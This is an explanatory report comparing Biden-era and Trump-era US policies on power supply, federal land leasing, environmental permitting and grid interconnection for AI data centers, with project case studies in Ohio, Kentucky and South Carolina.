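# US government policy on energy and permitting for AI data centers

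## What the two administrations say is holding data centers back

Since January 2025, the US government has used executive orders, agency rules, land leases and subsidies to try to get AI data centers built faster. An AI data center is a building or campus of computers that companies use mainly to train or run artificial intelligence models. Developers now measure the power needs of the largest planned campuses in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts (MW), about the output of one large nuclear reactor.

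The AI developer Anthropic estimated in *Build AI in America* (2025) that the US AI sector would need at least 50 GW of electric capacity by 2028. Anthropic wants more power and so has an interest in a high figure, but *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the independent Washington research institute CSIS, also describes a severe near-term supply crunch. Joe Biden and Donald Trump each issued an executive order on the problem in 2025, about six months apart, and Trump's revoked Biden's.

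### How a data center gets power, and who decides

Most data centers buy electricity from the grid. The developer applies to the local utility, which studies whether its lines and substations can carry the new demand and what equipment it must add. Engineers call the studies, approvals and equipment together "interconnection". The region also needs enough power plants to serve the site when demand is highest, which can mean building new ones for a large load (a single customer big enough to affect the regional grid). A developer can instead build its own plant beside the data center, often one that burns gas. This avoids some of the wait for the grid, but the developer must then wait for turbines, a pipeline and an air permit.

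Local, state, regional and federal bodies each control part of this. Local governments decide on zoning. States approve most power plants and transmission lines, and state utility commissions set retail rates, which determine how much of the cost of serving a data center households pay. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), an independent regulator, oversees interstate transmission and wholesale power markets, though most of Texas is on a separate grid largely outside its jurisdiction. Regional grid operators run the high-voltage network in much of the country; the largest is PJM, in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest. Federal departments control federal land and funding, issue certain permits, such as those for building in wetlands, and review tall structures that might interfere with aircraft or radar.

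A president can give orders to the Departments of Energy, Interior and Defense, but not to a county zoning board or a state utility commission. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) falls between these groups because it is federal but independent. Biden's order left independent regulators out of its definition of "agency", so it did not bind FERC, though his secretaries could consult its chair.

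### Biden's order: new clean power, at the developer's expense

Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on 14 January 2025, six days before he left office. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), gives agencies five principles. AI infrastructure should advance national security and US leadership in AI; make the economy more competitive and leave room for small developers; run on clean power; have community support and not raise energy costs for consumers and businesses; and benefit the people who build it.

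The clean-power principle required builders to match AI infrastructure with *new* clean generation. A data center that instead buys power from an existing reactor or wind farm takes that electricity from other customers. The region may then run short, or fossil plants may make up the difference and raise emissions. Biden wanted to prevent both. The companies developing and deploying AI were to pay for the infrastructure, including the power plants.

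The order defines "clean energy" as generation that emits little or no carbon dioxide in operation: geothermal, nuclear, solar, wind, hydroelectric and marine power. A plant that burns coal or gas qualifies only if it captures at least 90% of its carbon dioxide over the year and stores it permanently, which ordinary gas plants don't do.

The principles were guidance for agencies, while the firm requirements were in the leases that Biden planned for data centers on federal land. A tenant would have needed enough new clean generation, deliverable to the site, to match its electricity use every hour. This is much stricter than the yearly accounting that many companies use. For example, a 1 GW data center running around the clock uses 24 gigawatt-hours a day. Solar farms with a combined maximum output of 4 GW, producing a quarter of that on average, generate the same amount, so the developer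 would meet a yearly standard. But the panels produce nothing at night, so to match every hour the developer must add batteries that can power the site until morning, or a second source such as wind, geothermal or nuclear power. The order also asked for resources with "capacity value", the term grid planners use for output they can count on when demand peaks.

### Trump's plan and order: permits, the grid and dispatchable power

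The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, reproduces the infrastructure chapter in *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). In that chapter, the administration says AI is the first modern digital service to require vastly more energy generation than the United States has. It says American energy capacity "has stagnated since the 1970s" while China has quickly built out its grid, and that AI dominance depends on reversing this trend. The government's summary page, *America's AI Action Plan*, therefore calls for faster permits, a stronger and larger grid, and a workforce to build it.

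The history is imprecise, because US electricity output roughly doubled between the mid-1970s and the mid-2000s before staying nearly flat for some fifteen years. But the flat years are what matter here, because utilities, equipment makers and regulators had got used to a grid that hardly grew.

The administration blames regulation for the slow pace of construction, arguing that environmental permitting and other rules make it "almost impossible" to build at the necessary speed. In the plan's introduction, which the Center for a New American Security reprinted with comments in *Noteworthy* (2025), the administration promises to reject "radical climate dogma" along with red tape. Its permitting recommendations include exempting data center work from detailed review if it normally does no significant environmental harm, extending a federal program that publishes permitting timetables, and loosening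 rules under the air, water and toxic-waste laws. It also recommends that agencies open federal land to data centers and the power plants that serve them.

The plan first calls for stabilizing the existing grid by keeping important power plants from closing too early, using backup generators when demand peaks, and holding every region to national standards for adequate supply. It then seeks to get more out of the network through better grid management, upgraded lines, and ways for large customers to manage their consumption in critical hours. This last idea could matter a good deal for data centers. Planners size a grid for the few hours of highest demand, so a customer that can cut back in those hours may be able to connect without requiring a new power plant. For growth, the administration wants to connect "reliable, dispatchable power sources", meaning generation that operators can turn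 up on demand, as fast as possible. It also wants to embrace enhanced geothermal, fission and fusion, and to change power markets so that they reward stability. The grid recommendations do not mention wind or solar.

The plan identifies electricity as a bottleneck and also reports shortages of electricians and cooling technicians. Its chapter on innovation says slow adoption by large organisations holds back AI's benefits more than any lack of models or tools.

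Trump signed Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), on the same day. The order revokes Executive Order 14141 and creates a category of "Qualifying Projects" that can receive federal help. A data center or supply project qualifies if it has at least $500 million in committed capital spending, adds more than 100 MW of electric load, helps protect national security, or is designated by one of four cabinet secretaries. Supply projects include transmission lines, gas pipelines, chips and networking equipment. The power sources listed in the order are gas turbines, equipment for coal, nuclear and geothermal plants, and "any other dispatchable baseload energy sources".

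That phrase combines two different properties. Baseload plants run steadily day and night, as most US reactors do. Dispatchable plants adjust their output to demand, so a small gas turbine may run for only a few hours a day. The order does not define the combination, so it is unclear whether a solar farm with large batteries would count, though a secretary could designate one anyway. Order 14318 leaves wind and solar off its list but does not ban them, and the restrictions on them come from elsewhere.

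### Common ground, and the conditions that Trump dropped

Biden and Trump both wanted private companies to build advanced AI in the United States, and both offered them federal land. Both assumed that permits and power supply were slowing construction. They also both supported nuclear and geothermal energy. They disagreed about wind and solar, and about fossil plants without carbon capture, which Biden excluded from the power supply for his federal sites.

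The two administrations also differed over what to require of developers. In choosing tenants for federal sites, Biden's officials were to weigh plans for prevailing wages, apprentices and project labor agreements, which are collective agreements that unions and builders sign before hiring starts. Tenants would have had to meet security standards for their buildings, computers and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), report their investors, and sign an agreement with the government's AI Safety Institute on testing their models for serious risks. Trump's Order 14318 contains no labor conditions and does not require model testing. His Action Plan still addresses security, but it concentrates on keeping equipment from foreign adversaries out of data centers and their energy supply, and on separate high-security sites for the military and intelligence agencies.

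The two orders also differ on money. Biden's required tenants to pay every cost, including the agencies' work on environmental reviews. Trump's told the Commerce Department to launch a financial support initiative, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives. The two camps are closer on household bills than the orders suggest. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, also argues that households and small businesses should not bear the cost of energy infrastructure for huge data centers.

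### Restricting wind and solar during a shortage

Critics ask why the government is obstructing some of the power plants that companies want to build if the country is short of power. "They're creating scarcity," Harry Godfrey of the trade group Advanced Energy United told E&E News in *Trump's AI plan meets a stressed American electric grid*. According to the same report, new nuclear and advanced geothermal plants are years from commercial viability, and a new gas plant is at least five years away because of supply chain backlogs. The comparison with China raises the same question. China installed more solar panels in the first half of 2025 than the United States had in total, according to *OpenAI calls on U.S. to build 100 gigawatts of additional power-generating capacity* (Tom's Hardware, 2025).

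The complaint is based on a long series of federal actions. On his first day back in office, Trump told agencies to stop issuing new permits and leases for wind projects. Judge Patti Saris struck down that freeze on 8 December 2025, according to the National Wildlife Federation's *NY et al. v. Trump* (2026). The ruling became final in June 2026 when the administration dropped its appeal, Bloomberg Law reported in *Trump Administration Drops Its Appeal in Wind-Lease Pause Suit* (2026). Courts also blocked Interior's attempts to halt construction of individual offshore wind farms in five other cases, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *Federal Court Blocks Trump Administration Policies Restricting Wind and Solar Permitting* (2026).

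By then agencies had added narrower obstacles, which the law firm McGuireWoods lists in *Wind and Solar Energy Developers Should Review Preliminary Ruling Blocking Restrictions* (2026):

- In May 2025 Interior's chief lawyer returned to a stricter reading of offshore law that effectively blocked new approvals of wind construction plans.
- In July 2025 Interior required three senior officials, the last of them Secretary Doug Burgum, to approve at least 68 kinds of decision on wind and solar projects.
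- The same month the Fish and Wildlife Service shut wind and solar developers out of a website that speeds up endangered-species reviews.
- In August 2025 Burgum ordered his department to favour projects with high "capacity density", meaning average output per acre.
- In September 2025 the Army Corps of Engineers, which issues permits for work in wetlands and rivers, received direction to put wind and solar behind denser sources.

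On 21 April 2026 Judge Denise Casper blocked all five measures. Her injunction is preliminary and covers only the organisations that sued and, for most of them, their members. These groups had presented evidence that the measures endangered tens of gigawatts of capacity. Burgum first told senators that he disagreed but would process permits. Two weeks later he called it "absurd" for a single judge to decide how his department issues permits, and announced an appeal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Shouldn't Decide Interior's Permitting Rules, Burgum Says* (2026). Solar and wind projects on federal land have made little progress. By March 2026 Interior had begun to consider some solar projects again, but most of the wind farms under review during Biden's presidency had left the permitting pipeline, Stevenson (2026) reported in *Interior bends on solar, but wind energy on public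 lands remains stalled*. One Nevada solar farm that moved ahead in July may get its final decision by June 2028, Stevenson (2026) reported in *BLM advances solar project despite Trump's permitting squeeze*.

The measure with the widest reach, a freeze on Defense Department reviews of wind projects, also affects private land. Federal agencies review structures taller than 200 feet, which includes practically every commercial turbine, and the department checks them for interference with flights and radar. The department gradually stopped processing wind projects from August 2025 and halted its reviews completely on 7 May 2026, according to the court's *Opinion and Order*. The freeze held up more than 100 onshore projects with over 29,000 MW of capacity, the law firm Holland & Hart reported in *Winds of Change* (2026). Judge Karin Immergut ordered the department to resume reviews on 6 August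 2026. Six weeks later, nearly all the projects were still waiting because the government had introduced a "new analytical methodology", Heatmap News found in *Trump Keeps Wind Farms Waiting Despite Court Ruling* (2026). In late October, wind companies were still accusing the Pentagon of stalling, according to Raw Story's *Pentagon accused of sneaky dodge around judge's order to restart wind projects* (2026).

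Onshore wind farms produce about a third of their maximum output on average, so 29 GW of turbines would yield roughly 10 GW. That is substantial compared with Anthropic's 50 GW, even though some of these projects would have failed anyway and many are far from any data center.

The administration replies that such arithmetic is misleading. In the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Secretary Burgum Announces Order to Rein In Environmentally Damaging Wind and Solar* (2025), issued with the density order, Burgum called wind and solar projects "gargantuan, unreliable, intermittent". He considers them a poor use of public land compared with nuclear, gas and coal. The America First Policy Institute says data centers need highly reliable, dispatchable electricity more than many other customers do. In *Powering Intelligence*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that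 government mandates have favoured wind and solar and hastened the closure of coal and nuclear plants, leaving the grid more exposed to blackouts.

This is partly right. A megawatt of wind is worth less to a grid planner than a megawatt of gas, as Biden's own order acknowledged when it called for capacity value. That justifies building more dispatchable plants and perhaps ending mandates, but not holding back a wind farm that a private company wants to build on private land. The turbines still save fuel whenever they turn and leave gas plants free for calm hours. Capacity density is also an odd test of reliability, because it measures a plant's average output per acre and ignores whether power arrives when customers need it. In court, Casper found that the agencies had probably failed to explain why wind and solar deserved more scrutiny than other projects, though that finding leaves the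 engineering question open.

### Whether Biden's conditions would have slowed building

Supporters of Trump's approach can make the same charge against Biden's. Biden set a target of full operation by the end of 2027, but required data centers to have new clean power, matched hour by hour to their use, by the time they ran. New reactors could not be built by then, and no large US gas plant was capturing 90% of its carbon dioxide, so developers would have needed mostly solar, wind and batteries, in large quantities and close enough to supply the site. Biden also set sixteen selection criteria, some of which had little to do with speed, such as an applicant's effect on competition in AI. A developer in a hurry could reasonably have preferred to build on private land and use gas turbines.

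The main weakness of the objection is that companies could choose whether to accept the matching rule and the security terms, which applied only to those that wanted a federal site. Biden's government did burden fossil plants more widely, including through a 2024 environmental rule that would have required carbon capture at new gas plants running most of the time, but Order 14141 only attached conditions to a benefit. Trump revoked the order after six months, so nobody can show from experience how much delay those conditions would have caused. The restrictions on wind have a longer record, and they affect developers who sought only a routine clearance from the government.

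## Leasing federal land to data center developers

The federal government owns more than a quarter of the land in the United States. Departments can lease out many sites under existing law, so land is one of the few things a president can offer developers without new legislation. The Biden and Trump administrations both looked for sites near strong transmission lines but left tenants to arrange their electricity supply.

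### Biden's timetable and lease terms

Order 14141, as printed in the Federal Register, set a series of deadlines for "frontier" data centers, meaning those able to train models close to or beyond the state of the art:

- 28 February 2025: the Defense and Energy departments each identify at least three suitable sites, if possible.
- 15 March: the Interior Department identifies public land where companies could build clean power plants for those sites, and at least five zones for geothermal energy.
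- 31 March: Defense and Energy invite bids, which close within 30 days.
- 30 June: the two departments announce the winners.
- End of 2025: agencies finish issuing construction permits, or do so as soon as the law allows.
- 1 January 2026: target for starting construction.
- 31 December 2027: target for full operation.

The departments were to prefer sites with level, stable ground, clean air and nearby high-voltage lines with spare capacity, and to avoid wetlands and rivers. Bidders had to explain their financing, construction schedule, security measures and planned AI training. Winners still had to apply for a lease and the necessary permits. The departments were to reserve at least one award for a consortium of small or medium-sized organisations if a qualified one applied.

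The tenant would own the data center and pay a fair market price for the land. It would also pay for transmission lines and the eventual removal of the buildings. The main conditions were the hourly matching with new clean power, the security standards and the agreement on model testing. Other terms served wider policy goals, such as requiring the tenant to plan to offer some of its spare computing power to startups. The tenant also had to give the government access to its models for national security work at market rates or better, and either buy some advanced chips made in the United States or plan to make such chips usable in its data centers.

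Trump left Biden's order in force until July 2025. The Department of Energy (DOE) published a list of 16 candidate sites that April, more than a month late, and asked companies how they might use them. It did not invite proposals until September, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). Trump had revoked the order by then, so no company signed a lease on its terms.

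### What the government offers under Trump

Trump's Order 14318 keeps leasing but drops those conditions. It directs Interior and Energy to offer suitable sites for Qualifying Projects, and the Defense Department to lease land on military bases competitively where this fits the military's needs. The order also allows data centers on Interior's land, which Biden had wanted only for power plants. The Air Force offered about 3,100 acres on five bases in October 2025.

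DOE has gone furthest toward leasing federal land for data centers. It owns national laboratories and former nuclear weapons and uranium enrichment sites, many of which have large buffer zones and high-capacity grid connections. In July 2025 it picked four of its 16 candidate sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. It then asked for proposals for each site.

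Developers could propose a data center with its own power supply, a similar project built in phases, or energy infrastructure alone, according to Mondaq's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-Located Power*. The Department of Energy (DOE) said it preferred innovative energy sources, including nuclear and geothermal. At Savannah River, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of DOE that runs the site, asked the tenant to finance, permit, build, operate and decommission the whole project. The Department of Energy (2025) likewise told bidders at Oak Ridge that the lease covered only the use of federal land.

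Tenants also take on a legal risk if the government cancels their leases. The law on offshore wind sets out what the government owes a company whose lease it cancels. DOE's data center leases have no equivalent formula, according to Latitude Media's *How Trump's attacks on offshore wind could put data centers at risk*. A tenant could negotiate protection in its contract, but a company about to spend tens of billions of dollars would probably prefer protection in statute.

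The projects have reached very different stages:

| Site | Developer | Planned campus | Planned power | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | SB Energy | 10 GW | 10 GW, at least 9.2 GW of it gas | 189 acres leased; some land cleared, no foundations (November 2026) |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield, with NextEra Energy for power | 1.8 GW | 2 GW of gas, up to 2.6 GW of batteries | Developer chosen; DOE still working on the lease (August 2026) |
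| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum | 1 GW | 2 GW, first gas and later nuclear | Lease negotiations (July 2026) |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | None | – | – | Proposals turned down for now (August 2026) |
| Idaho National Laboratory | – | – | – | Chosen as a site; later progress unclear |

A place on the list does not guarantee a lease. DOE offered two parcels at Oak Ridge, of 95 and 150 acres, and received proposals before its December 2025 deadline. Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that DOE has since rejected the proposals to concentrate on leases at Portsmouth and Paducah. A DOE spokesman gave no other reason and did not rule out data centers at Oak Ridge later.

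He did not mention Idaho among the department's priorities, but this is only weak evidence that the project has stalled. He also omitted Savannah River, where DOE had chosen a developer only a month before.

That developer is Amentum, an engineering contractor that plans a 1 GW data center with 2 GW of generation on the site, starting with gas and moving to advanced nuclear reactors. The project will have a large surplus of electricity to sell if all 2 GW run at the same time, but the surplus could be much smaller if the reactors replace the gas plant.

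### Does Paducah have electricity to spare?

The uranium enrichment plant in Paducah, Kentucky, shut down in 2013. DOE expects the cleanup to last until 2065 and cost about $17 billion, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). In July 2026, DOE chose the investment firm Brookfield to develop a data center campus at the site and NextEra Energy to build and own the power supply. The partners put the private investment at more than $100 billion and expect to finish construction in 2031. Kentucky's utility regulator must still approve the power supply agreement.

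NextEra plans 2 GW of gas plants and up to 2.6 GW of batteries for a 1.8 GW campus. Together, the plants and batteries would provide more than the campus needs, leaving electricity for the regional grid and lowering bills, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026).

The sum of 4.6 GW is misleading because it includes batteries, which only store electricity that a power plant has already produced and typically lose more than a tenth of it in the process. The gas plants alone exceed the campus's demand by only 0.2 GW, and they will sometimes stop for maintenance or break down. If their output over a year is 90% of the maximum, it will average 1.8 GW, which is what the campus would use at full load.

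The batteries would help the grid when demand is highest. DOE has not said how long they could run, but four hours is common for large grid batteries. If they ran that long and all the equipment was working, the project could send 2.8 GW to the grid for four hours on a hot evening. The gas plants would generate 2 GW and the batteries would add 2.6 GW, of which the campus would use 1.8 GW. Recharging the batteries would take about 12 GWh. The gas plants' spare output over the other 20 hours would supply 4 GWh, and the other 8 GWh would have to come from the grid, mostly at night.

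On such a day the project would deliver about 11 gigawatt-hours and take back 8. If the gas plants ran at 90% of their output, it would take back slightly more than it delivered.

DOE's claim is therefore reasonable for peak hours, which largely determine how many power plants a region needs. It is weak for electricity over the whole year, unless the campus runs well below its maximum power. The campus could average 80% of its maximum, for example, which would leave about 0.36 GW of gas generation free before battery losses. But that surplus would come from computers not using their full allotment of power, and a tenant short of computing capacity will try to use it.

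### Portsmouth: a federal project mostly on private land

By far the largest project is now at Portsmouth, which was not among the four sites DOE chose in July 2025. In November 2025 DOE proposed to lease out 189 acres of the former enrichment plant there. The proposal relied partly on the Hall Amendment, which lets the department lease out property it does not need at sites it is closing, according to DOE's *Lease of Real Property (Batch 1 Property) at Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant* (2025). DOE's *Environmental Site Assessment (ESA) of Batch 1 Leased Property* (2026) confirms that the tenant, Pike County Portsmouth DC LLC, had its lease by late April 2026. The tenant is affiliated with SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investment group SoftBank.

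OpenAI leases from SB Energy under a separate 20-year contract, which covers 8 GW of computing equipment on the 10 GW campus, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (2026). *Route 23, Ohio* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), citing SB Energy's securities filings, reports that Nvidia will supply the computing systems and has guaranteed up to $105 billion of OpenAI's obligations in case OpenAI becomes insolvent or fails to pay.

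In those filings, which it made to sell shares to the public, SB Energy lists 17 buildings with 8,024 MW of computing capacity, an average of 472 MW each. It expects a "substantial majority" of the buildings to stand outside DOE's property (Salley, 2026, *Beyond the PORTS Fence*). The *SB Energy* page of Baxtel, an industry directory, places only the first building on the 189 acres. If that is right, and DOE leases out no more land, the federal site will hold about 6% of the computing capacity.

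SB Energy's permit applications also place the complex on private land. *A company's plan for a massive data center complex in Pike County* (Forster, 2026) reported in June that the company had applied to the state to build there. SB Energy's *FAST-41 Initiation Notice Portsmouth Data Center* put the entire complex on about 2,700 acres of private land next to the federal site. The company asked for help with an Army Corps of Engineers permit, for which it had applied on 27 May, and said it needed no permitting support from DOE. In November it halved the project area in its permit application after concerns about cultural sites, according to *Concerns about cultural sites lead to the downsizing of proposed locations* (Forster, 2026).

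Building on private land also makes local agreements more important. On 18 November, Pike County commissioners approved a non-binding term sheet that the county and SB Energy had finalised at 1:30 that morning (Salley, 2026). Under the published terms, each building would be exempt from property tax for 15 years. In return, the company would pay local bodies about $1.5 billion if it completes all 17 buildings (Pike County, 2026).

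DOE, SB Energy and state officials held a groundbreaking ceremony in March 2026, and DOE expected construction to start that year, according to CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants*. By October the state had approved one construction stormwater authorization, but available records did not show final approval for every part of the project. Satellite images from late October and early November showed cleared land near the first two building sites, but no foundations. On 19 November SB Energy still listed the whole campus as contracted but not under construction, according to Quartr's *SB Energy (SBE) investor relations material* (2026).

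The federal land's main advantage is probably the power lines around it. The old plant used enormous amounts of electricity to enrich uranium by gaseous diffusion, and SB Energy says in its filing that the local lines have spare capacity partly because the plant has closed. OpenAI expects the first 800 MW of the campus to open in 2028 and to run mainly on the existing grid, according to *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus* (Forster, 2026). But a data center on the neighboring farmland can use those lines too. The lease may still have helped by giving the project a federal sponsor and an early site, and DOE benefits because SB Energy has promised to pay for faster cleanup. None of this suggests that a lack of land had been holding developers back.

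### Who will build the Ohio gas plants?

After the first 800 MW, the campus depends on new power. According to a March fact sheet from the Department of Energy (2026), SoftBank and SB Energy would add 10 GW of generation, including at least 9.2 GW of gas, with $33.3 billion of Japanese funding under a trade agreement. For comparison, the largest US power station, the Grand Coulee Dam, has a capacity of about 6.8 GW. SB Energy would also pay for $4.2 billion of transmission work with the utility AEP Ohio, make spare power available to other customers, and cut its consumption or supply backup power in emergencies.

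If SB Energy keeps these promises, other customers will avoid much of the cost of serving the campus. But the promise of spare power has the same weakness as at Paducah. Ten gigawatts of generation for a 10 GW campus leaves no margin at full load, so any large surplus would come while the campus is incomplete or partly idle. Paying for lines also does not add generation, and until the new plants open, the first 800 MW will add to demand in PJM, a region already short of capacity.

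Outside analysts saw "more potential pitfalls than promise" in the plan, according to Gearino (2026), in *A Massive, Trump-Backed Power Plant May Be Too Big to Succeed*. When SB Energy filed to go public, it had about 2.2 GW of solar and battery projects in operation but no data centers or gas plants, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy's IPO filing* (2026). The company does not expect to own or operate the Ohio gas plants. Another SoftBank affiliate is developing them, and an entity jointly owned by the US Commerce Department and an affiliate of a Japanese state lender would own them.

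It is unclear how the gas plants are being funded. SB Energy wrote in its request for federal permitting help that the Commerce Department had already awarded money for them, but says in its securities filing that it has no agreement with a government body on their funding, construction, ownership or operation. Both statements could be true if the other SoftBank affiliate holds the award, but investors in SB Energy would then be relying on a deal that their company is not a party to.

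Cape Fear Advisors also traced the project through state and grid records. A 1.77 GW gas plant is the most advanced, with state hearings on 10 December 2026 and 6 January 2027. A 5 GW plant had not reached a formal application by mid-November, and a third plant, of about 3.5 GW, appeared only in a PJM filing. Nobody had applied to build the gas pipeline by 12 November. SoftBank took a $3.7 billion charge that month to give up some of its reservations for power equipment. SB Energy says it still has access to turbines that fit its schedule, but in its latest filing it describes the gas plants as "not yet financed or constructed". OpenAI may be able to withdraw if the campus falls behind, because its leases include termination rights tied to milestones.

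## Environmental permits and grid connection

A developer with a site still needs permits to build on it and usually a grid connection. The president has far more control over federal permits than over grid connections.

### Why many data centers need no federal review

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions before taking them. Leasing federal land, funding a project and approving a permit can all count as major actions. But a company that builds on private land with its own money, and fills no wetlands, may never need a federal decision, in which case NEPA does not apply. On-site gas turbines usually need an air permit, but state or local officials normally issue it, and Congress has exempted actions under the Clean Air Act from NEPA.

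If NEPA applies, the quickest route is a categorical exclusion, which covers a class of actions that an agency has found normally have no significant environmental effect. Otherwise the agency writes an environmental assessment or, if it expects significant effects, a full environmental impact statement. Impact statements took about four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018. A 2023 law limited impact statements to two years and assessments to one.

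NEPA probably slows the power supply more often than it slows the data center itself. Interstate gas pipelines need FERC's approval, new commercial reactors need a federal license, and long transmission lines in the West often cross federal land.

### The permitting tools in Trump's order

Biden's permitting deadlines mainly served the data centers he planned on federal sites. Trump's Executive Order 14318 offers help to any Qualifying Project, including those on private land. The Federal Register version gave agencies ten days to list existing categorical exclusions that could help such projects, and directed the White House Council on Environmental Quality to coordinate new ones.

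Trump's order is also meant to keep federal money from triggering NEPA review. The law already excludes financial aid if the agency has little control over how the recipient uses it. The order presumes this whenever aid covers less than half of a project's cost. A $2 billion power plant with a $900 million federal loan would not need review unless it also needed a federal permit or federal land. The 50% threshold does not appear in the statute, so a court could reject it.

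The director of FAST-41, the federal program for permitting timetables, can list a Qualifying Project and its review schedule on a public website, and can then try to have it classed as a "covered project". FAST-41 does not waive any permits, but agencies coordinate their reviews of covered projects under a common timetable, and opponents have two years to sue instead of the usual six.

The order calls for a single endangered-species consultation covering common construction activities over the next ten years, so that wildlife officials do not have to start again at each site. The consultation begins only after the Interior and Energy departments have identified federal sites. The order also tells the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to change air, water and toxic-waste rules that affect Qualifying Projects, and to find polluted former industrial sites that developers could reuse.

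Agencies have acted on several of these instructions. In January 2026 the Army Corps of Engineers added data centers to a nationwide permit for commercial buildings, which lets developers avoid an individual permit if they destroy no more than half an acre of wetlands and other waters. The permit is more useful for a single building than for a campus covering thousands of acres. EPA said in September 2025 that it would let companies start construction before they had an air permit, but only on parts of a plant that emit no pollution. It later set looser emission limits for gas turbines that stay at a site for up to two years. DOE moved most of its NEPA rules into guidance, which it can revise more easily.

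It is hard to say how much time any of this has saved. A faster permit speeds up a data center only if the developer is otherwise ready to build, and many are waiting for turbines or a grid connection. Any time saved may also be partly due to the Supreme Court, which told judges in May 2025, before Trump's order, to defer more to agencies on how much a NEPA review must cover.

The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so opponents generally have to challenge the rules and permits that follow from it. Firmer protection against lawsuits would require legislation. In December 2025 the House passed the SPEED Act, which would apply NEPA to fewer actions and set a 150-day deadline for lawsuits. Days later, Interior halted work on five offshore wind farms, and leading Senate Democrats broke off talks on a permitting deal because they did not want to speed up permits that the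 administration could still withhold from wind and solar. Any bill not enacted before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

### Why a grid connection takes years

When a developer asks a utility for 500 MW, engineers model the network at times of high demand and check that it could still serve everyone if a major line or transformer failed. They also check what would happen if the data center suddenly stopped drawing power. Data centers in PJM did this on 22 July 2026, switching nearly 3.9 GW of demand to their own generators after a routine fault on a transmission line, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026). Grid operators must balance supply and demand from second to second, so losing that much demand at once can destabilize the grid much as losing several power plants can.

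If the studies find a weakness, the utility has to fix it. Large transformers often take two to four years to arrive, and a long new transmission line can take a decade. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*, a large data center would probably have to wait for every necessary upgrade before getting full service in PJM.

Developers lengthen the wait by applying to several utilities for a single data center, because engineers then study demand that will never appear. This also makes forecasts unreliable. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) cites ComEd, the utility serving Chicago, which told PJM to expect 11 GW of additional demand by 2040, 6 GW more than it had expected a year earlier. PJM as a whole forecast that peak demand would grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centers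 accounting for 30 GW.

### DOE asks FERC for a national rule

In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright used a rarely invoked power to propose a rule to FERC. According to the law firm White & Case, the rule would apply to customers of at least 20 MW that connect directly to the interstate transmission system. These customers would pay standard deposits and the full cost of the network upgrades they need. Grid operators would study their connections together with those of new power plants, because a plant beside a data center can reduce the need for new lines.

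The proposal raised an old legal question about state and federal authority. The Federal Power Act leaves retail sales and local distribution to the states, and a data center that buys electricity from its utility is a retail customer. But the data center may connect to a line that FERC regulates, and DOE argued that this gave FERC authority over the connection. States have traditionally overseen such connections, so a national rule would have moved part of that authority to the federal government.

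PJM (2025) objected on practical grounds, warning FERC that a uniform process would have its own costs and delays and could disrupt the existing queue for power plants.

On 18 June 2026, FERC ordered each of the six grid operators it regulates to justify its rules for large loads or propose better ones within 60 days. It did not adopt a national rule, saying the regions differed too much for one. The orders themselves did not change any rules, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. Sorg and Paullin's *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (2026) reports that they fell short of what the administration had wanted.

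In its order to PJM, FERC asks for clear study procedures, more transparency about upgrade costs, and new services for customers that can cut their power use when the grid is strained. FERC mostly regulates the transmission service that a utility or other supplier buys on the data center's behalf, rather than the data center itself, because that service is closer to its traditional jurisdiction.

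FERC's model was the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid from North Dakota to northern Texas. SPP charges large customers a $10,000 application fee and a study deposit of at least $100,000, partly to discourage speculative requests. It offers a quicker study for a power plant that serves only a large load no more than two substations away. Since June 2026 it has also been able to connect a data center for up to seven years before all the upgrades are finished, if SPP can interrupt the data center's supply.

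That last option could save the most time. A data center that can switch to batteries or postpone some computing during the few hours when the grid is short of capacity could open years earlier. Developers still have to decide whether the interruptions are worth it, since leaving AI chips idle is expensive.

### FERC rejects PJM's plan to cut data centers first

New lines do not help if there are too few power plants. In its last two auctions for future generating capacity, PJM bought less than it needed. In August 2026 it asked FERC to let data centers connect anyway, on the condition that they be among the first to lose grid power in an emergency. POWER Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen* explains that this condition would have applied only to the part of their demand that no new capacity covered.

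PJM would have divided the cuts among its utility areas in proportion to their uncovered demand, according to the American Public Power Association. For example, if PJM needed to cut 800 MW from two areas with 1 GW and 3 GW of uncovered demand, they would have had to cut 200 MW and 600 MW respectively. PJM (2026) called the plan "cooperative federalism" because PJM would set each area's cut while states helped decide how to make large customers comply.

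FERC rejected most of the plan on 9 October. It found that the plan intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory, according to Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (2026). FERC had also denied a complaint by PJM's independent market monitor over the grid operator's authority to turn large loads away, RTO Insider reported. The monitor wanted new data centers to wait until there was enough generation and transmission to serve them.

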